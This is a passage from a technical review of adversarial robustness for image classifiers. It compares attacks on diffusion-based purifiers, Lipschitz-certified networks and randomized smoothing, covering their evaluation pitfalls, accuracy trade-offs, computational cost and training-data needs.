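Diffusion purifiers combine all of these difficulties. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, runs a large network many times in sequence, and computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate values from every run. Nie and colleagues avoided this storage with the adjoint method, which recovers those values by solving a second equation numerically. Using AutoAttack with these gradients, they measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

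Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that numerical errors were spoiling the adjoint gradients used to attack DiffPure. They instead differentiated directly through a shorter denoising process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. They ran 200 steps of PGD on 512 images, averaging each gradient over 20 random runs, and then purified each attacked image once before classifying it. The new gradients are also approximate, but they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for adjoint gradients. *ADBM* reports a similar figure of 45.83%, using exact gradients computed by recalculating the intermediate values instead of storing them.

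The result also depended on the attack. With the new gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.60%, almost 17 points above the result for PGD with averaging. AutoAttack was designed for deterministic classifiers, yet it remains common in tests of purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) states that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, but uses it with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training.

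Testing with weak attacks can even produce the wrong ranking of designs. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that uses the received image as a guide. Under BPDA, Lee and Kim measured about 75% robust accuracy with or without guidance. Under PGD with better gradients, the version without guidance kept 38.44%, while two guided versions kept 24.06% and 6.88%. The worst of these under attack had the best clean accuracy, at 93.75%. These results fit the concern that guidance can bring the perturbation back.

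Purification also failed to make an adversarially trained classifier more robust. One such network kept 69.03% accuracy on its own, but 58.24% with a diffusion purifier in front and 52.97% when the purifier added more noise. Lee and Kim's improved purifier, which cleans an image eight times with varying amounts of noise, reached 55.82% on CIFAR-10, about ten points below an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255 it reached 42.15%, slightly better than the 39.11% from adversarial training. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested this purifier only with the attack that had broken earlier ones, not with one designed for it.

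### One attempt or many

These evaluations purify each attacked image once. If a perturbation fools the classifier on 20% of random purifications, the defence will usually pass a single test. But an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of fooling the classifier at least once.

DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, came with a stricter rule, under which the attack succeeds if any of ten purifications leads to an error. It is based on the assumption that only some of the purifier's random paths are vulnerable, and is designed to ignore the misleading gradients from the rest. In *DiffBreak* (2024, later presented at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in how DiffHammer and other attacks computed gradients. Rounding could make the time steps differ between the forward and backward calculations, and standard software left out the gradient that flows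 through guidance. They corrected these errors and tested 256 images.

The results below are robust accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DiffHammer's figures are the ones Kassis and colleagues cite, and its earlier figures come from ordinary PGD under the same rule.

| Evaluation | Purifier | The attack succeeds if the classifier errs on | Earlier figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
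| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | a single purification | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP | a single purification | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| DiffHammer | DiffPure | any of ten | 36.91 | 22.66 |
| DiffHammer | GDMP | any of ten | 31.05 | 27.54 |
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure | a single purification | 62.11 | 48.05 |
| Kassis and colleagues | GDMP | a single purification | 24.53 | 19.53 |
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure | any of ten | 22.66 | 17.19 |
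| Kassis and colleagues | GDMP | any of ten | 27.54 | 7.03 |
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure | the majority of ten | none | 39.45 |
| Kassis and colleagues | GDMP | the majority of ten | none | 16.80 |

Three separate studies of DiffPure found 46% to 48% for a single purification, so most of the further drop to 17% probably comes from giving the attacker more tries. Kassis and colleagues call the single test statistically invalid, which seems too strong. Over many images, it gives a fair estimate of how often a one-time attack succeeds, but it is a poor guide to the success of an attacker who can try again. The stricter rule is also harsher than it sounds. The evaluators check ten purifications at every step of the attack and stop at the first error, so an attack of 100 steps can get up to 1,000 tries.

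A majority vote restores some of the protection. If a perturbation fools 20% of purifications, a vote over eleven is wrong about 1% of the time, but if it fools 60%, the vote is wrong about 75% of the time. Voting therefore helps only while the attack fools fewer than half of the purifications. Even with voting, DiffPure's 39.45% is well below the accuracy of good adversarially trained networks at the same budget. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was 12% to 21% when any error counted as a failure and 30% to 33% with a majority vote.

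The largest correction was to the result for MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the received image only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and purified each image 128 times. They measured a robust accuracy of 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure, and 25.78% when the copies were decided by majority vote.

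### What purification does to a perturbation

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images further from the original photographs, so it was not simply removing the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Even a deterministic version increased the distance to 2.81. Purification also made the images less similar to the originals on a standard measure of visual structure.

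Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own random noise. When Yuezhang and Wei held that noise fixed, images from a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 ended up within 0.24 of their common centre. The purifier moves the photograph and its perturbed copies to nearly the same new place. This shrinks the perturbation about fourfold, measured from the purified clean image, even though the perturbed copies end up farther from the original photograph than they started.

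This shrinkage predicts how much protection remains once randomness no longer helps the defender. Yuezhang and Wei let the attacker use the same noise as the defender and varied the amount of noise added. At the lowest noise level, perturbations kept on average 55% of their length and robust accuracy was 0.1%. At a higher level they kept 23% and accuracy was 23.7%, and at the highest they kept 20% and accuracy was 35.3%. The protection that remains without the help of randomness is therefore a kind of local smoothness. However, the shrinkage is an average over random directions, and an attacker can look for directions in which perturbations shrink less.

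When attacker and defender drew their noise separately, ordinary PGD left 71.9% accuracy, and averaging over runs reduced this to 59.3%. Fixing the noise so that they shared it reduced accuracy to 23.7%. Yuezhang and Wei attribute the difference to masked gradients, since even the averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for the noise actually used. A real attacker cannot normally know fresh noise in advance, so 23.7% is a better estimate of accuracy when the noise is predictable than of accuracy against a single attempt.

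Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured the response of eight purifiers pixel by pixel. They added random changes of 16 brightness steps to five copies of an image, purified each copy and compared the results with the purified original. Few locations returned to their original response. Many shifted in the same direction whatever the sign of the change, and others still varied with it. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it.

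For random purifiers, part of this pattern could be an artefact, because all five comparisons use the same baseline, an average of ten random runs. Even if the added changes had no effect, that baseline would be the highest or lowest of the six averages a third of the time, and all five differences would have the same sign. The threshold for counting a response removes some of these cases but not necessarily all. Simple filters and JPEG compression don't have this problem because they give the same output every time.

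The locations that remained sensitive overlapped between purifiers, which suggested that one attack might work against many. Wang and colleagues built perturbations against a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and tried them unchanged on the other eight purifiers. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the classifier made errors on 58% to 96% of the images, or 79.5% on average. With DiffPure, the error rate rose from 4.8% on clean images to 63.6%. All the systems shared one classifier, which the attacker knew, so this does not show that the attack works when both the purifier and the classifier are secret.

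### What defenders can reply

These attacks take a lot of computation. Lee and Kim's needed up to 4,000 gradient calculations per image, each through a series of denoising steps. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), which purifies speech recordings, uses BPDA with averaging because exact gradients take so much. This makes the evaluation practical, but surviving BPDA is weak evidence of robustness, since GDMP kept 75.59% accuracy under BPDA and only 24.06% under a better attack. Wang and colleagues' shortcut took only 2.3 minutes per image. At that rate, a thousand images would take about 38 hours, which is slow for a researcher comparing many defences but manageable for an attacker with one target.

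Räber and colleagues provide better evidence for the defence. Their compression models are deterministic and most let gradients be calculated directly, so the usual reasons for misleading gradients are weaker. They tried several attacks designed for compression. One replaced the compressor's gradient with that of a network trained to imitate it, another tried to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible, and a third used gradients from a version with a different realism setting. With a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet at 4/255, the best of the models that produce realistic detail kept 39.0% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for its less realistic version and 5.2% for JPEG.

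Räber and colleagues argue that masked gradients do not explain this. Accuracy fell to 21.1% at 8/255 and 6.4% at 16/255, as one would expect if the attack was getting useful gradients. But the attacks ran for only ten steps by default, compared with 200 in Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 tests, and they tested the best model only with PGD. Its accuracy of 39.0% is about the same as the 39.11% that Lee and Kim list for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though the test conditions differed. The results are good enough to justify testing realistic compression against stronger attacks, but they don't yet establish that it resists a determined attacker.

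A defender can also argue that security only has to make an attack more trouble than it is worth. DiffPure is useful by that standard, because it classifies nearly half of attacked images correctly on the attacker's first attempt at 8/255, while an undefended classifier usually gets almost all of them wrong. That may be enough for a service that blocks an account after a few failed attempts. It is much less useful in a spam filter, where, as Kassis and colleagues note, attackers can resubmit as often as they like. Transfer between purifiers weakens the argument further, because an attacker can spread the effort of making one perturbation over many targets.

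### Inside and outside the certificate

A correct Lipschitz certificate holds inside its radius even if the attacker has the weights, exact gradients and unlimited time. Resubmitting an input can help an attacker against denoised smoothing, but not against a Lipschitz certificate, because each smoothing vote uses fresh noise and has a small chance of error. If the allowed error is 0.1% per vote, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 tries could be as high as 63%. The defender can lower the allowed error with only a small reduction in the radius.

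Neither certificate covers changes beyond its radius. Kassis and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands of samples per image and that its guarantees exclude invisible changes that exceed the certified radius. Their low-frequency attack produces such changes by spreading smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limiting a measure of perceived difference instead of an ℓp norm. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, it left about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. It left 0.78% when the classifier behind DiffPure was adversarially trained. These results are not comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack may change individual pixels by more, but they matter to a defender who cares about every invisible change.

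### What evaluation would settle the matter

A convincing test of a purifier would first specify what the attacker may do, including the number of attempts and whether the noise is secret. It would then report accuracy for one purification, for repeated attempts and for the vote the defender plans to use. The evaluators would hold the noise fixed and check the computed gradients against small measured changes in the output. They would add attack steps and random samples until accuracy stopped falling, and include attacks that use no gradients or transfer from other purifiers. People who did not build the defence should design at least one of the attacks. The test set also needs to be larger than usual, because with 256 images a result of 48% has a sampling uncertainty of about ±6 percentage points.

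Even then, an attack would only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Settling the question for a particular system requires attacking and certifying it at the same budget and getting nearly equal figures. On MNIST, Tobler and colleagues got the two figures within 1.72 percentage points of each other. For purifiers on CIFAR-10 the gap is still wide. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, so a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 covers it. Sun and colleagues' smoothing method certified only 6.7% of images at that radius, while the best attack on DiffPure with a majority vote at 8/255 left 38% correctly classified.

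## What each defence costs in accuracy and computation

Adversarial training cut the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, and Lipschitz constraints and denoised smoothing also lower clean accuracy. If the images themselves make this loss unavoidable, a defender can only choose how much of it to accept. A Lipschitz network certifies an image in one forward pass (a single run from input to scores), while a smoothing certificate usually takes thousands of passes.

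### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches that of y only 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time.

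An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy, giving them the same distribution as weak features from the other class. A classifier that relies on their average then falls from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

No combination of the features does much better. Under attack, 95% of inputs have a correct strong feature and weak features that point to the wrong class. Among clean inputs, 5% have an incorrect strong feature, and these look the same as attacked inputs from the other class. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so if it classifies an attacked input correctly, it misclassifies the clean inputs that look the same. The attacked cases are 19 times as common, so a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a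 robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, and at most 76% for one with 96%. More training data would not help, because the bound applies to every classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same conflict in MNIST. A linear classifier with ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while a robust one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained ordinary classifiers on more of the weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

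In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that real images don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They found that in CIFAR-10 the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, or 54 brightness steps, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. An attacker who moved two images towards each other, each by the usual limit of 8/255, would reduce the distance between them by only 0.063.

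If every pair of images from different classes is at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier that withstands all changes smaller than r must exist. Give each class the score

(distance from x to the nearest image of that class) / r,

and predict the class with the lowest score. An image scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for any other. Moving it by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. Yang and colleagues state this as a result about local slopes, but the scores never change faster than 1/r anywhere. A global Lipschitz bound therefore need not cost any accuracy when the classes are this far apart.

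However, the theorem concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in a data set. If 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each are drawn from Tsipras and colleagues' constructed problem, any two almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attacker's 0.06. By Yang and colleagues' test, these classes are even better separated than those of CIFAR-10, yet no classifier for them is both highly accurate and robust. Random inputs with thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart in ℓ∞, so a wide gap between classes in a sample is weak evidence that the full classes are separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the separation in the sample holds for the whole distribution.

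People can recognise photographs despite pixel changes of 8/255, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. Later versions of adversarial training raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is better evidence that much of the accuracy loss was avoidable. It is still unclear whether the remaining loss is avoidable.

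### Robust classifiers that training does not find

A training algorithm may be unable to find a robust classifier even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for specially constructed problems. For any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an algorithm can learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. But any learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%.

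Robust accuracy can be low because there is too little training data, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. Suppose each input has 22 features that are 1 or −1, and a secret table assigns a random label to each of the 4.2 million possible patterns. One more feature equals the label times 0.01. A linear classifier that uses only this last feature is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker who can change the input by 0.01 can erase it. A classifier that contained the whole table would still be right every time, but 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of the table. The learner has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%.

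Photographs are much easier to learn from, because what a model learns from some cats helps it recognise others. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that poor generalisation accounts for part of the loss in accuracy. The most robust training methods they tested, including adversarial training, all had large gaps between training and test accuracy. When they added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to two of these methods, the gaps narrowed and both clean and robust accuracy on test images improved.

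### Moving a Lipschitz network along the trade-off

A defender can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy by changing the loss used to train a Lipschitz network. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, describe a common form of this loss, which they trace to *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) and later papers:

cross-entropy of softmax((z − ξy)/τ).

Here z is the vector of scores, and y is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The offset ξ lowers the correct class's score during training, so that class must outscore the others by more than ξ to stay ahead. The temperature τ sets how quickly the loss levels off once the lead exceeds ξ.

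With two classes, let m be the correct score minus the wrong one. The loss is log(1 + exp(−(m − ξ)/τ)), where τ is the temperature and ξ is the offset. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network classifies one photograph correctly with m = 0.7 and misclassifies another with m = −0.1. With τ = 1 and no offset, a small increase in m reduces the loss only 1.6 times as much for the misclassified photograph as for the correctly classified one. Much of training therefore goes toward widening margins that are already positive. With τ = 0.1 the ratio is about 800, so training concentrates on mistakes, which favours clean accuracy. Keeping τ = 0.1 and adding an offset of 0.5 lowers the ratio to about 8, because a margin of 0.7 is then only slightly above the offset.

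Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by τ has the same effect as allowing it a Lipschitz constant L of 1/τ, so Chiron and colleagues drop τ and vary L directly. Changing L during training can produce a different classifier, but rescaling the scores afterwards changes only the network's confidence. Predictions and certified radii stay the same because rescaling multiplies the margin and L by the same factor.

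Chiron and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Their results, in per cent, show how far the choice of L matters:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 budget 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.95 | 0.28 | none |
| Adversarially trained | 86.99 | 61.88 | none |
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
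| L = 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| L = 16 | 85.49 | 46.14 | 47.20 |
| L = 32 | 86.73 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
| L = 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.59 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.93 | 53.04 | 63.06 |

The network with L = 1 does worse than the one with L = 4 on every measure, so here the tighter limit lowers accuracy without improving robustness. Dividing the L = 4 network's scores by four would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions or radii, so a network with L = 1 could have done equally well, but minimising the loss produced a worse one.

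Above L = 4, clean accuracy trades off against certified accuracy. Raising L from 4 to 16 adds 7.3 points of clean accuracy and removes 14.9 points of certified accuracy. As L rises, the network loses its certificates much faster than its resistance to AutoAttack. At L = 128 the certificates are almost useless, because certifying a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) requires a margin of 25.6, but about a third of the images still withstand AutoAttack at a budget 3.5 times that radius.

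The adversarially trained network has about the same clean accuracy as the one with L = 32, but its accuracy under attack is 20 percentage points higher. Choosing the L = 32 network therefore means losing a lot of empirical robustness in exchange for certificates on 31% of images at a smaller perturbation budget.

Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, finds L automatically. It adjusts L during training to calibrate the network, so that, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. After each pass through the training data, it uses held-out images to find the temperature T that would best correct the network's confidence, then replaces L with L/T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so L falls. On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 all led to final values near 35, within 3% of one another.

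Chiron and colleagues call this a principled point on the trade-off. But calibration does not depend on an attacker's budget, and without an offset LiST certifies only 34.5% of images. With an offset of 3, its results are close to those for L = 4. The main improvement is in the confidence values, which differ from actual accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for L = 4.

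### The best certified results

Larger networks can improve both clean and certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues reached 85.0% clean and 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with LipNeXt, their network of orthogonal matrices and pixel shifts. For ImageNet, they trained separate networks for a small and a large budget.

The best ImageNet results for denoised smoothing come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who adapted a pretrained classifier to denoised images. The table also includes Sun and colleagues' measurements of Carlini and colleagues' method, which uses an unadapted classifier. Both smoothing systems use noise of σ = 0.5, and all perturbation budgets are in the ℓ2 norm.

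| Method | Data set | Budget | Parameters | Extra training data | Test images | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 256 million | none | full set | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 36/255 | 2 billion | none | full set | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 2 billion | none | full set | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing, adapted classifier | ImageNet | 0.5 | 639 million | pretrained classifier | 100 | 79 | 74 |
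| Smoothing, adapted classifier | ImageNet | 1 | 639 million | pretrained classifier | 100 | 79 | 64 |
| Smoothing, unadapted classifier | ImageNet | 0.5 | 857 million | pretrained classifier | apparently 500 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
| Smoothing, unadapted classifier | ImageNet | 1 | 857 million | pretrained classifier | apparently 500 | 74.4 | 52.4 |

The parameter counts for smoothing include both the denoiser and the classifier. The figure of 500 test images is inferred from Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results, which are all multiples of 0.2%.

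The undefended ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used has 88.6% clean accuracy. Denoised smoothing lowers this by about 14 percentage points at σ = 0.5 and about 33 at σ = 1. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 32 points below that classifier's at the small budget and 48 points below at the large one, partly because the classifier had extra training data. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt is 8 points below Chiron and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18, but a larger version trained with generated images almost matches the ResNet-18, with 92.7% clean accuracy.

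Purification can cost less clean accuracy. DiffPure kept 89.02% on CIFAR-10, though it gives no certificate.

On ImageNet at a budget of 1, the smoothing systems certify 30 to 42 percentage points more images than LipNeXt. Sampling error can't explain the gap. Hedayatnia and colleagues' 64%, measured on 100 test images, has an uncertainty of about ±9 points, and even the bottom of that range is more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%.

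Pretraining could explain part of smoothing's advantage over LipNeXt. The smoothing systems use classifiers pretrained on other images, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 allows a somewhat fairer comparison. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone, Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% of images at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certified 43.3% at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42. Smoothing therefore seems to have an advantage at larger radii even without pretraining.

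Increasing the size of a Lipschitz network is unlikely to close the ImageNet gap alone. In Hu and colleagues' tests on 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a budget of 1 rose by about 1.8 points each time the parameter count doubled. At that rate, gaining 30 points would take 17 doublings, or about 130,000 times as many parameters.

A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic, while the smoothing results allow a 0.1% chance of error per image. Hu and colleagues consider this too high for security-critical systems and say that reducing it would take many more noisy copies. But even with the same number of copies, a much lower error rate reduces the largest certifiable radius only slightly. Rounding errors could also make a Lipschitz certificate wrong.

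### Computation per image

Smoothing must run both the denoiser and the classifier on every noisy copy. On one graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14.07 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies, or 1.4 milliseconds per copy. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 test images would take 39 hours, or 16 days with 100,000 copies each. Their own method, which chooses a noise level for each image, took 22.58 seconds per image.

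For ImageNet, parameter counts give a rough comparison of computation. Hedayatnia and colleagues run 639 million parameters on 10,000 copies of each image, while LipNeXt runs 2 billion parameters once. If the time for each pass were proportional to the number of parameters, smoothing would take about 3,200 times as long. The true ratio could be quite different, because networks vary in how often they reuse each parameter across an image.

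*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compares both approaches on labelling every pixel in a street scene. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the Lipschitz network guaranteed that on average at least 81.8% of pixels would keep the correct label, and took about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing an ordinary network with 80 noisy copies of each image gave 83.1% in 62 seconds. At a budget of 0.17, the Lipschitz network guaranteed 77.3%, and smoothing with 120 copies gave 84.8% in 63 seconds.

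Massena and colleagues conclude that their method is about 600 times faster, but this factor doesn't carry over to classification. At the larger budget, doubling the copies from 60 to 120 added only about three seconds, so most of the minute must go on something other than running the network, probably the statistical tests for about a million pixels. A classifier needs only one such test per image, but its certificates usually take thousands of copies.

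Massena and colleagues also applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network, using small photographs of pets. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and took about 2,000 times as long as the Lipschitz bound, before it could guarantee more correct pixels. Differences in architecture or training data can't explain this gap, because both certificates used the same network. The comparison still favours the Lipschitz bound, because the network's design keeps that bound tight, and smoothing would work better with a network trained for it. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing with many copies, or with a diffusion model, outperforms Lipschitz networks when computing time is not a concern.

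Purification usually takes less computation than a smoothing certificate but much more than a single pass. DiffPure removes noise over many steps, and Hedayatnia and colleagues note that its computation grows in proportion to the starting noise level t*. If a diffusion model divides its full range of noise into 1,000 steps, starting from t* = 0.1 takes 100 passes through the denoiser. A majority vote over ten purifications takes 1,000 passes, a tenth of the number in a certificate with 10,000 noisy copies. The steps of each purification must run one after another, while smoothing can process many copies at once, so extra hardware speeds up smoothing more than purification.

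At Sun and colleagues' rate, a smoothed prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, takes about 0.14 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

Most of the computation for a Lipschitz network goes into training. Hu and colleagues' largest network took 17.8 minutes for each training pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, and a new task would need a new network. Denoised smoothing can use a published denoiser and classifier, with some fine-tuning for the best results. A defender with few images to classify may therefore use less computation overall with smoothing. But smoothing needs thousands of passes for each image, so with enough images it uses more computation than training a Lipschitz network.

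### What a fair comparison would need

To compare the two approaches fairly on accuracy and computation, researchers would have to train both on the same data with the same total computation. The Lipschitz network, the ordinary classifier and the denoiser would all learn from the same images, including any used for pretraining. Researchers would measure each approach's loss of accuracy against the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy with no defence. They would then certify the same few thousand test images at the same ℓ2 radii, with an allowed error of one in a million for smoothing.

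They would also need to report certified accuracy at several levels of computation per image. A Lipschitz network can use extra computation for more parameters, and smoothing can use it for more noisy copies of the image. But smoothing with σ = 0.5 and an allowed error probability of one in a million needs at least 80 copies to certify a radius of 0.5 and 601 to certify a radius of 1, even if every copy gets the same label. If there is time for fewer passes than a radius requires, only the Lipschitz network can certify it.

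With more time per image, the result would depend on how much of smoothing's current advantage comes from pretraining. If a pretrained Lipschitz network matched smoothing at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, it would give the same protection with a small fraction of the computation. If it still certified 30 percentage points fewer images than smoothing, the gap would have to come from the Lipschitz constraint or from how researchers train under it.

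## What each defence needs from its training data

A denoiser learns its corrections entirely from its training images. A defender can compute a Lipschitz bound from a network's weights alone, so the validity of a Lipschitz certificate does not depend on the training data. However, the number of images that a Lipschitz network classifies correctly with a useful radius depends heavily on that data.

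### What stays true on any input

If a network trained on CIFAR-10 has a Lipschitz constant L = 1, its certificates also hold for inputs unlike its training data, such as an X-ray or pure static. The label will be wrong, because none of the ten classes fits, but no perturbation within the certified radius can change it. Denoised smoothing's probabilistic guarantee also holds for unfamiliar inputs.

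A smoothness measure computed from data may not bound a layer's response to perturbations unlike that data. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) argues that a layer's spectral norm is too pessimistic because it covers directions that real data never take. The paper replaces the norm with an "empirical Lipschitz constant", the largest ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ over the inputs x that the layer receives from an observed data set. But an attacker's perturbation δ need not resemble those inputs. If W is diag(2, 0.1) and all the data lie along the second axis, the empirical constant is 0.1, yet the layer doubles any perturbation along the first axis.

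Chen and colleagues try to lower the network's Lipschitz constant by setting small values inside it to zero, using thresholds they find in one pass over the training images. The method raised an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.70%. It can't support a global certificate, though, because a value that crosses its threshold jumps away from zero, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

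### Five points for every doubling

To measure the effect of training set size, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* and certified them at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. They made k times as many passes over a subset k times smaller, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. The earlier *Pay attention to your loss* trained one architecture on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10, without the random crops and flips that would have artificially enlarged the smaller subsets.

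Results on two other data sets suggest that the straight line is the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, certified accuracy barely rose at first as images were added. On MNIST, it levelled off as it approached 100%. When Prach and Lampert kept the data fixed and increased only the computation, accuracy rose much less and the curves flattened. With long enough training, a fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, so building assumptions about images into the network did little to make up for missing data.

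They offer a rough explanation for the constant gain. Suppose the answer for a test image depends on its k nearest training images. The nth training image to arrive is among those k with probability k/n. Going from n to 2n images therefore changes the group about

k·(1/(n+1) + … + 1/(2n)) ≈ 0.69k

times, whatever n is, so each doubling offers the same number of chances to improve. On CIFAR-10 the distance to the nearest training image shrank roughly as n^(−1/28). At that rate a doubling brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance takes about 270 million times as many images.

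A theorem in the same paper guarantees a robust nearest-neighbour classifier, but, like the covering argument, it needs a number of images that grows exponentially with the dimension. For CIFAR-10, if some classifier withstands every ℓ∞ change of 8/255, the required number of images has over 4,600 digits.

### Why robust learning needs more images

Ordinary networks can learn from faint detail that a robust network can't use. Prach and Lampert showed this by sorting the directions of pixel space by how much the CIFAR-10 images vary along them (their principal components) and training networks on selected directions only. The results are percentages on test images, except for the variance:

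| Directions kept, of 3,072 | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |

Directions 513 to 3,072 carry only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% accuracy. A small perturbation can overwrite a signal that faint. The first 16 directions are strong enough to survive, but an ordinary network trained on them fitted 99% of the training images and got only 43% of the test images right. CIFAR-10 therefore resembles a milder form of the constructed problem with the secret table, because the features that a perturbation cannot erase take many examples to learn.

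### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting occurs when a network resists perturbations of its training images much better than perturbations of new ones. Prach and Lampert produced an extreme case by training a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 passes over the data, without crops or flips, using a loss that required wide margins. The network was certifiably robust on almost every training image at a radius of 1, but on far fewer test images at any radius.

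This contradicts a common view of Lipschitz networks. A year earlier, Prach and Lampert had themselves written in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) that fitting the training data generally seemed harder than generalising. Hu, Leino and colleagues also blamed underfitting in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), because the best architecture at the time could not even overfit CIFAR-10. Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since Prach and Lampert needed a great many passes over the training data to reach robust overfitting.

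When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt without adding data, its clean accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy fell. So a large Lipschitz network needs more training images, though a small one may well underfit.

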